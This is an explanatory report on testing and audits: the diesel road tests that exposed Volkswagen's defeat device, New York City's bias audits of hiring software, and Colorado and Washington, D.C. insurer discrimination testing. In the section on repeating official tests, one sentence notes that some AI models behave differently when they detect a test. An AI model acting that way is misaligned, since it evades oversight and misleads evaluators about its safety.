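The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired CAFEE, the engine-emissions centre at West Virginia University, to test diesel cars sold in America. The project exposed Volkswagen, but according to CAFEE's timeline (2019), the ICCT had wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could achieve low emissions of nitrogen oxides. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the centre's award at about $69,000.

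Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments that sampled their exhaust. Most of the routes were in California and covered a range of traffic and terrain. One car also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, two of the three also ran on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, allowing a comparison of road and laboratory results for the same car.

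Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed at or below the limit except on hilly roads, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results. The two Volkswagens also used different equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, which made a single faulty part an unlikely cause.

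The measurements showed a large gap but not its cause. The researchers, who had no power to stop Volkswagen from selling the cars, submitted their report in May 2014. Volkswagen told the regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions were to blame, and it announced a voluntary recall that December. California's regulator then tested repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report. By EPA's account, they did so only after the regulators had made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

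### Why repeating the official test would not have helped

Back-checks like those in Gujarat, which repeated the same measurements, would have cleared Volkswagen. Its cars had low emissions in the official test and would have had them no matter who ran it, including EPA. The West Virginia team found the problem because it tested the cars under different conditions.

Volkswagen already knew about the violation, so it would have learned nothing new from better audits. Stronger incentives to confess would probably not have helped either, because confessing would have meant repairing hundreds of thousands of cars or taking them off the road, and waiving the gravity-based penalty would not have covered that cost. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, so a published safety evaluation can be misleading even if no engineer intended it.

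Other makers' cars also did much worse on the road. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder found in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* that 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the certification standard in urban and rural driving. Ram 1500 pickup trucks reached about 25 times the standard on highways. In Europe, the ICCT reviewed tests of diesel cars built before on-road testing became part of the rules in 2017. It found "suspicious" levels of nitrogen oxides in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group.

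A high reading on the road does not prove that a maker cheated, and the ICCT set its own threshold for "suspicious". Some cars may have had emission controls that their makers tuned to the laboratory test and that worked badly outside it. The difference hardly matters to people breathing the exhaust, and in either case a laboratory pass was poor evidence of a car's emissions on the road.

Road test results vary with traffic, hills, weather and the driver. The first Volkswagen's emissions varied more than twofold between routes. That is too much variation to rank two cars that differ by 10%, but it hardly matters when a car emits at least 15 times the limit. A regulator can therefore use a fixed test to compare products and a varied one to check whether the fixed test can be trusted. EPA moved in this direction a week after its notice to Volkswagen, when it told carmakers that it would add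 evaluations designed to look for defeat devices to its own testing (letter reproduced in The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). These evaluations work best if carmakers cannot predict them, since a company that knows the conditions in advance can design its software to pass.

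## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. The law leaves employers to judge whether they need an audit and gives them and their auditors wide choice over the data, whereas EPA decides which cars need an emissions test and how carmakers must run it. Employers must publish the audit results, so outside researchers have been able to examine more than a hundred of them.

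### What the law requires

The law covers an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score or classify candidates for a job or a promotion. The job must be based at an office in the city or be a remote job tied to one. The law applies to tools used for screening as well as for the final decision, but not to software that only looks for people who have not yet applied.

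For the law to apply, the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, lists three ways an employer can meet that condition. It can rely on the tool's output alone, give the output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors is not covered, so whether an employer needs an audit depends partly on how it uses the tool.

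An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains what "independent" means in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor that sells the tool, hold a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. But the department does not approve auditors, and its guidance does not treat the audit fee as a conflict of interest. These are still company-paid audits, like those that produced so many false readings in Gujarat, and the employer or vendor picks the auditor.

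The employer must then publish a summary that includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also give candidates ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and the department's guidance states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws prohibit discrimination, including city laws that a different body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces. But an employer can publish a terrible result, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144. The law relies on publicity. Its reasoning, as described in *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), is that job seekers who can see the results will make informed choices about where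 to apply, and that this will push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

### How the audits measure bias

The audits report an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate (the share of its applicants whom the tool advances) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

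Under the four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in this example is exactly 0.8. The rule is only a rough guide, because an employer with a lower ratio may be able to justify its method, and one with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case.

The rule does not adjust for group size. If a tool treats two groups identically and advances half of each on average, but one group has 25 applicants and the other is very large, the small group's ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about 11% of the time. With 400 applicants in the smaller group, this would almost never happen. The department sets no standard of statistical significance, but it lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This removes some misleading ratios but also hides what happens to small groups.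 In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the audit calculates an impact ratio by comparing the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Even if the auditor calculates this ratio correctly and publishes it in full, it can miss a disparity at the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's.

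### What 116 audits reported

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these audits. The team included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for civil rights. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so the team spent hundreds of hours looking for every one published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Some employers and auditors had overwritten earlier results by posting new audits at the same web address. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of job.

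In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

An earlier count by Wright and colleagues looked much more reassuring, with only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) below 0.8 across 13 reports. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because this one counts ratios and the other counts audits with at least one low ratio. The 13 reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio among 30 is therefore weak evidence that a tool is biased, especially if it concerns a small group.

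Both counts are only as reliable as the auditors' data. Three quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used records of real applicants, which the law calls historical data. Another 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records, and 9% did not make the source clear. The department has set no requirements for test data. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median regardless of how the real tool scores applicants, so a biased tool would pass as easily as a fair one. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

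Pooled historical data can also hide a disparity at one employer. An auditor may combine the records of several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and each advances 50 of the men. One advances 50 women and the other only 30, so their impact ratios for women are 1 and 0.6. The pooled ratio is 0.8, and both employers can publish it.

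Readers usually cannot tell how much of an audit comes from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in them. They think the reports probably drew on the same analyses, though coincidence could explain some of the matches.

Auditors applied even the basic formula in different ways. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible under the city's definition because every group's rate is divided by the highest one. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate.

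Some companies also claimed more than the numbers could support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

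### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, this information was missing for well over half of them. The department forbids auditors to infer the missing details, for instance by using software that guesses race from a name. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could change the results. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and let *x* be the number of applicants of unknown race. The group's true selection rate would be lowest if all *x* belonged to it and the tool had rejected every one of them, and highest if the tool had selected them all:

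*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing each end by the top group's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, the highest selection rate for any group was 0.5, and the race of another 60 applicants is unknown. The first group's reported ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If all 60 belonged to this group and the tool rejected them, the group's rate would be 40 / 160 = 0.25 and its ratio 0.5. If the tool selected all 60, the rate would be 100 / 160 = 0.625 and the ratio 1.25. This group would then have the highest rate, and the former top group's ratio would be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. An employer that published 0.8 would therefore not know which of the two groups its tool disadvantaged.

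More information about the missing applicants narrows the range. The table continues the example, holding the top group's rate at 0.5.

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 60 applicants | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so all 60 could belong to the group | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| A third of them belong to the group, the same share as among known applicants | 0.67 | 1.00 |
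| The tool selected 24 of the 60, and any of the 60 could belong to the group | 0.59 | 1.03 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied the first approach to every audit that gave the number of missing applicants. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, as in the table's second row.

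Both percentages count ratios whose lowest possible value is under 0.8, so they don't estimate how many tools break the four-fifths rule. The first assumption is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants can't all be Black and also all be Asian, and the researchers say they are unlikely to all come from one group. The second is more moderate, but the researchers' reading of earlier research suggested that people whose details are missing probably differ from the rest. The true ratios could therefore be much better or worse than the published ones, and the audits don't contain enough information to determine which.

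Auditors could improve on this without asking applicants for more information. The tool has already scored the applicants whose race is unknown, so an auditor could publish how many of them it selected, as in the table's last row. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this, but the law doesn't require it.

### Why the absence of an audit proves nothing

Most employers have published no audit. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues could find audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although nearly all of them use software to handle applications.

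It is tempting to conclude that nearly everyone was breaking the law, but the figures cannot show that. An employer with no published audit might

- use no such tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be withholding it;
- send its notices to candidates privately;
- have posted its documents where the students did not find them.

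An outsider cannot tell which of these are violations and which are not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to comply, because each employer decides whether the law covers it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, and two supplied audits that the students had missed.

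Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, or prompt an investigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. According to Wright and colleagues, an employer that doesn't publish could owe the city at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. The city law offers no protection in return for disclosure, whereas the EPA lowers the fines of companies that report their own violations. The federal threat may have weakened since, though private lawsuits are still a risk. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) mentions a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts the main law on job discrimination.

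There is some direct evidence that companies withhold audits. Several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. People in the industry also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked about it, though it may have just stopped using the tool.

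However, employers and vendors published the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found in more than half of the audits, so they are not hiding every unfavourable number. The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, but nobody can tell by how much without seeing the unpublished ones.

Wright and colleagues would make coverage depend on what a tool does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, rather than on how much weight the employer says it gives the score. They also suggest a public collection of audits and a minimum impact ratio. The first two changes would make it easier to identify employers that lack a required audit. A minimum ratio would attach consequences to the results, but would also give employers and auditors a stronger reason to choose data that barely meets it.

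### What auditors said about their work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Some well-known auditors declined to take part, and those who did had a commercial interest in how cities regulate AI. But much of what they said was unflattering to their own trade, which makes it easier to believe.

Getting the data was often the hardest part. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors usually hold the records and have no obligation to hand them over. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and confidentiality agreements sometimes blocked access altogether. One auditor described the vendor as an adversary and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the necessary data. The city could not easily make vendors responsible instead, because most are based outside its jurisdiction.

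The same auditor thought cheating would be easy. The city gives almost no guidance on how to sample applicants, so an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said their own firm would never do this. If another firm did, readers of the published summary would be unlikely to notice, because it contains totals and not the underlying records. Lenders could do something similar by choosing a model that makes them look fair.

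Some auditors also reported continued guessing of applicants' race and sex, usually from their names, although the practice is banned. One described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the American population is. Other clients argued that, because they had never collected data on race or sex, their tools could not be biased. Without such data, a company cannot find a disparity even if one exists.

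The interviewees disagreed about what independence meant. For some early audits, employers used another of their own departments, reasoning that it was independent, although the city's guidance rules out anyone who works for the employer. Many auditors had existing relationships with their clients. Several also sold them advice on preparing for audits or managing AI, and two said this work paid better than the audits. American law bars the auditors of public companies from selling certain other services to the same clients, but Local Law 144 has no such rule. One auditor thought working closely with clients helped, because it improved their record-keeping and made a better audit possible.

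The auditors also described some encouraging effects. One said that some clients were reluctant to share data at first but gave full access after early results pointed to a problem. Another said that the audits had prompted clients' staff to discuss how their company used AI and had left them with a written description of the system. Effects like these could reduce discrimination even if the published ratios are unreliable, but nobody has measured whether they have.

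### How the city checked the audits

The department could have compensated for some of these weaknesses, since it can question employers in ways that job seekers and researchers cannot. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, reviewed the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two about these tools during that period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's line for enquiries and complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that an operator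 told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which audits hiring tools under the law and so has an interest in demand for audits.

Complaints would be scarce even if every call got through. The department asks people to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation. A rejected applicant whose employer gave no notice may not know that a tool was used, so employers that disclose less are less likely to attract complaints.

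The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, the department missed 94% of them. That is an upper-end estimate, because the Comptroller's staff called them only potential violations, and nobody has since established how many were real. One company may also account for several of them, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved.

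This check on the regulator suggests that a company could not have learned much from the department's failure to object to its audit. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an existing audit complies, because the earlier reviews may have missed legal defects.

The department did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether an audit complied, and its staff did not follow the department's own workbook for enforcement cases. Deciding whether pooled or invented data could support the numbers in the required table takes much more expertise than checking whether a web page contains the table.

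The department took the names of the 32 companies it reviewed from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had published. Every company on those lists had posted something, so the review left out the larger group of employers that had posted nothing, including any that should have. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

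### The city's reply and enforcement in 2026

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is only weak evidence of compliance, because an agency that receives two complaints in two years and examines only companies that have published audits would see little non-compliance even if it were common.

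Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It agreed to write clearer instructions for complaints, track each complaint to its outcome, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate, which could show how much weight an employer gives a score. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. The department will therefore still depend on complaints to discover employers that publish nothing.

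The department has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November 2026 the department had more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine's AI strategy also emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October.

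There is no clear public sign yet that this has led to penalties under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. The Comptroller's staff, who had access to the department's files, described enforcement actions as rare and found that the department had not checked whether companies fixed the problems.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees. A separate bill, which Hoodline reported in May 2026, would create an office to take online complaints about AI, inform the public and recommend cases for enforcement. A working complaint portal would fix the misdirected calls, but applicants would still need to know that a tool had assessed them before they could file a complaint.

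## Insurers testing for racial discrimination in Colorado and Washington, D.C.

New York City gave its hiring auditors a formula but let employers decide whether they needed an audit. Colorado, by contrast, requires life, car and health insurers either to report each year on how they use outside consumer data and algorithms or to sign a statement that they use none. But by mid-2026 the state's regulator had still not decided how insurers should test for racial discrimination. In Washington, D.C., the regulator did the testing itself, collecting insurers' records and measuring the racial gap in car insurance prices.

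### Colorado's rules

In 2021 Colorado passed SB 21-169, which bans insurers from unfairly discriminating by race, sex, disability and several other traits. The law focuses particularly on data from outside the usual insurance application, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership and education.

The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) defines unfair discrimination by three conditions. The data or model must correlate with a protected trait, its use must produce a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. Roughly, an insurer may charge one group more on average if that group also costs more to insure. To test fully for unfair discrimination, an insurer therefore needs to know who belongs to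 each group, how each group fared and how much each group cost to insure. The law does not require insurers to ask applicants their race.

Insurers' filings under the law are confidential. Nobody can obtain them through a public records request or use them in a private lawsuit, and the regulator may publish only aggregated or anonymised data unless the insurer consents. This removes one reason that New York employers have for hiding a bad result, the risk of a lawsuit. However, outside researchers cannot collect and compare insurers' reports as they did with New York's audits.

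The Colorado Division of Insurance began with life insurance in 2022. According to its *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023), a survey found that life insurers varied widely in how prepared they were, and that some were considering the kind of statistical testing the law envisages. The Division then split its work into a rule on how insurers manage their models and a rule on how they test them.

Only the first rule, Regulation 10-1-1, exists. It took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended it to car and health insurers on 15 October 2025. An insurer must have its board oversee the use of outside data, keep an inventory of its models, monitor how they perform and document how it chooses vendors. Each year it files a report of at most ten pages covering thirteen such items. An officer signs a statement that the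 insurer complies, or the insurer submits a plan to fix any problems.

One of the thirteen items is a description of statistical tests for discrimination, carried out under "requirements established by the Division". The Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft of those requirements in September 2023 but had not adopted any before the first full reports were due, so in October 2024 it told life insurers to leave the item out. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division limited this waiver to the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025 and told insurers to describe their tests in later reports.

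The Division dropped that deadline when it reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's industry summary, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers all three kinds of insurer and lasts until the Division adopts testing rules. Life insurers' next reports were due on 1 December 2026. Unless the Division adopted testing rules before then, those reports could still omit testing more than five years after the law passed.

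### What a report can show without an agreed test

A report without test results is still useful to the Division because it identifies who is responsible for each requirement and summarises how the insurer keeps track of its models. The Division can ask for the underlying documents or open an examination. An insurer that has to list its models may also notice one that nobody has been monitoring.

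But the report cannot show whether Black applicants are refused more often than white ones. Two insurers with the same committees, policies and inventory could produce identical reports, and their officers could truthfully sign them, even if the gap in approval rates between white and Black applicants was one percentage point at one insurer and ten at the other.

The missing test also weakens the duty to fix problems. The regulation requires insurers to have controls that remedy unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", but there are no such requirements. The statute's general ban still applies, but an insurer that never measures its outcomes is unlikely to discover a violation. For the 2025 amendments, the Division first proposed requiring insurers to document an evaluation of their outside data for bias. The final version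 omits this, according to *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise.

An insurer that tests voluntarily and reports the result chooses how to estimate race, which outcome to examine and which differences between applicants to adjust for. It could truthfully report that approval rates do not differ by race among people with similar credit scores, even if its use of credit scores causes a large racial gap in approvals. Adjusting for credit scores removes the part of the gap that they cause.

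### The draft test, step by step

The 2023 draft would have taken most of these choices away from life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* sets out the following procedure for any life insurer that uses outside data in underwriting, meaning its decisions about whom to insure and at what price:

1. **Estimate race.** The insurer uses a method called BIFSG to label applicants as Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White. It includes everyone who has applied since it began to use outside data.
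2. **Compare approvals.** It runs a logistic regression, a statistical model of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how each group's approval rate differs from that of White applicants. It may adjust for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. **Apply two thresholds.** It goes further only if the *p*-value is below .05, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time, and the gap is at least five percentage points.
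4. **Compare prices.** A linear regression does the same for the yearly premium per $1,000 of cover. The insurer goes further if the difference has a *p*-value below .05 and the group's rate is at least 5% above the average for all policies.
5. **Look for the cause.** An insurer that crosses the thresholds for approvals or prices fits a model of that outcome using all its variables, then fits it again with race added. If the coefficient (the estimated effect) of any outside-data variable differs between the two, that variable counts as unfairly discriminatory, as does any model that uses it. The insurer must fix the problem and test again.
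6. **Report.** It sends the results to the Division every April, along with the number of applications it left out and the reasons.

The draft still leaves insurers some discretion because the five adjustments in the second step are optional. An insurer could choose among 32 combinations and report the most favorable result. It would have to disclose which adjustments it used, but not the results it would have gotten with the others.

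The fifth step can also miss the kind of variable it is meant to find. Suppose a life insurer charges $1.00 per $1,000 of cover to homeowners and $1.50 to everyone else, and that 60% of its Black customers and 30% of its white customers do not own a home. The average rates are then $1.30 for Black customers and $1.15 for white customers. If the two groups are the same size, the Black rate is about 6% above the overall average, which is enough to trigger the search for a cause. But the first model reproduces the price formula exactly, with a coefficient of $0.50 for not owning a home. Adding race cannot improve a perfect fit, so the coefficient stays at $0.50 and the test does not flag home ownership, even though it accounts for the whole gap.

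This comparison would make more sense if the models predicted deaths or claims instead of the insurer's own prices. If home ownership predicted early death only because it stood in for race, its coefficient would shrink once race was added to the model. The draft never uses deaths or claims, although the statute's definition of unfair discrimination depends partly on losses.

### How BIFSG estimates race

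Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) estimates a person's race from their first name, surname and address, using published tables of how common each name is in each racial group and where members of each group live. The RAND Corporation developed an earlier version that used only surnames and addresses. Ioan Voicu, of the US Treasury's banking regulator, added first names in 2018.

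The method starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and updates it twice:

P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the insurer divides each race's product by the sum of the products for all races. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname, first name and address are unrelated to each other.

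The table works through an applicant with invented numbers. The address is a census block, a small area such as a city block.

| Race | Share of people with this surname | People with this first name, per 10,000 of the group | People living in this block, per million of the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.55 | 10 | 1 | 5.50 | 10.6% |
| Black | 0.38 | 20 | 6 | 45.60 | 88.3% |
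| Hispanic | 0.04 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.03 | 5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3% |

Based on the surname alone, the best guess would be that the applicant is White. But the first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and Black people are six times as likely to live on the applicant's block, so together these make Black far more likely. If the block's figures for White and Black were reversed, to 6 and 1, the same names would give an 80% probability that the applicant is White.

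A test that requires a single label for each person uses the most likely race, which in the table's example would be wrong about 12% of the time. The probabilities can still be accurate across many people. If a method is well calibrated, about 90% of the people it gives a 90% chance of being Hispanic will describe themselves as Hispanic.

### What wrong labels do to the result

Wrong labels mix the groups together, which usually makes them look more alike. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 83% of Black ones, a true gap of 7 points. Of the people labelled Black, 80% are Black and the rest are white. Of those labelled White, 10% are Black. If the errors are unrelated to the insurer's decisions, the measured approval rates are

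- labelled Black: 0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 90% = 84.4%
- labelled White: 0.1 × 83% + 0.9 × 90% = 89.3%

The measured gap is 4.9 points, which is the true gap of 7 points multiplied by the difference between the two shares (0.8 − 0.1). The draft's threshold is 5 points, so this insurer could stop testing even though its true gap is well above that. With these error rates, the true gap would have to exceed about 7.1 points before the insurer had to look for a cause.

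Mislabelling can also overstate a racial gap if the mislabelled people differ from others of their race in ways that affect the outcome. BIFSG relies partly on addresses, so it tends to label Black people in mostly white areas White, and white people in mostly Black areas Black. The insurer's decisions may also vary by area, for example because credit scores are lower in some areas. In the next example, both approval and the labels depend entirely on the kind of area in which an applicant lives.

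| | Labelled Black | Labelled White | True rate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 800, of whom 80% approved | 100, of whom 90% approved | 81.1% |
| White applicants | 200, of whom 80% approved | 900, of whom 90% approved | 88.2% |
| Measured rate for the label | 80% | 90% | |

The shares of wrong labels are the same as before, and the true gap is again about 7 points, but the measured gap is 10 points. An insurer with a true gap slightly above 4 points could measure 6 and have to investigate.

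The labels alone can't show which kind of error dominates. An insurer or regulator could find out by asking a sample of applicants their race and comparing the answers with the labels. New York City bars auditors of hiring tools from guessing applicants' race, which avoids these errors but leaves many applicants out of the ratios.

### Insurers' objections to the method

Insurers objected to Colorado's approach before the draft test existed. Morelli reports in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* that the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, called an early version of the governance rule "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional body, supported the aim of preventing unfair discrimination but published the most detailed criticism of the draft test.

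The Academy warned that insurers can reach different conclusions by applying BIFSG in different ways, such as with 2010 or 2020 census data. The draft could address this by specifying one version and one set of tables. Debevoise adds that the method introduces "a significant error rate", which is harder to fix. Errors about individuals matter less when comparing group averages, but as the examples show, they can still move an insurer across a threshold. The draft requires a single label for each person. Using the probabilities in the regression instead would remove the shrinkage if the probabilities are accurate and the errors are unrelated to outcomes.

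The Academy's second concern was the *p*-value, because even a trivial gap is statistically significant in a very large sample. The draft's five-point threshold largely solves this problem for approvals, but the test can still miss real gaps at small insurers. If an insurer has 100 Black and 100 white applicants, with true approval rates of 83% and 90% respectively, the test will detect the 7-point gap only about 30% of the time, even with perfect race labels. The draft partly compensates by adding each year's applications to the earlier ones. A regulator could also pool the records of several small insurers, though pooling can hide a gap at one of them.

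The Academy also pointed out that adding any variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients. The draft sets no minimum size for the change, so even a trivial one would make a variable fail. Real pricing formulas are rarely as simple as the home-ownership example, and the coefficients of most variables would probably change a little. The fifth step could therefore pass a variable that causes a large gap and fail one that causes almost none. Setting a minimum size would prevent only the second error.

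The Academy thought the first comparison should allow an adjustment for health history, since a life insurer has an obvious reason to consider it. Without that adjustment, the test could flag an insurer only because one group of applicants was in worse health. But every added adjustment can hide discrimination that operates through the factor being adjusted for. As a compromise, the draft left health out of the first comparison, which served as a broad screen, and included it in a second stage that looked for the cause. This would be reasonable if the second stage worked.

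The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version of the testing rule in June 2024 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). The Colorado Division of Insurance held a meeting on it that September (American Academy of Actuaries, 2024). Neither version had become a rule by June 2026.

### How Washington, D.C., ran its own test

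The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) instead collected data from insurers. Its staff had questioned the use of credit scores, education and other non-driving factors in car insurance, but found that the data to study them did not exist. After a public hearing in June 2022, the department ordered every company selling private car insurance in the District to hand over records. It received data from 23 insurers on quotes, premiums and losses from 2019 to 2021.

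The department hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which had also advised Colorado's regulator, to do the analysis. ORCAA applied BIFSG to all the insurers' customers in the same way and gave each person the most likely label. It matched about 94% of addresses to a census block and used names alone for the rest. The main analysis covered policies with one driver and one vehicle, which make up 64% of car policies in the District.

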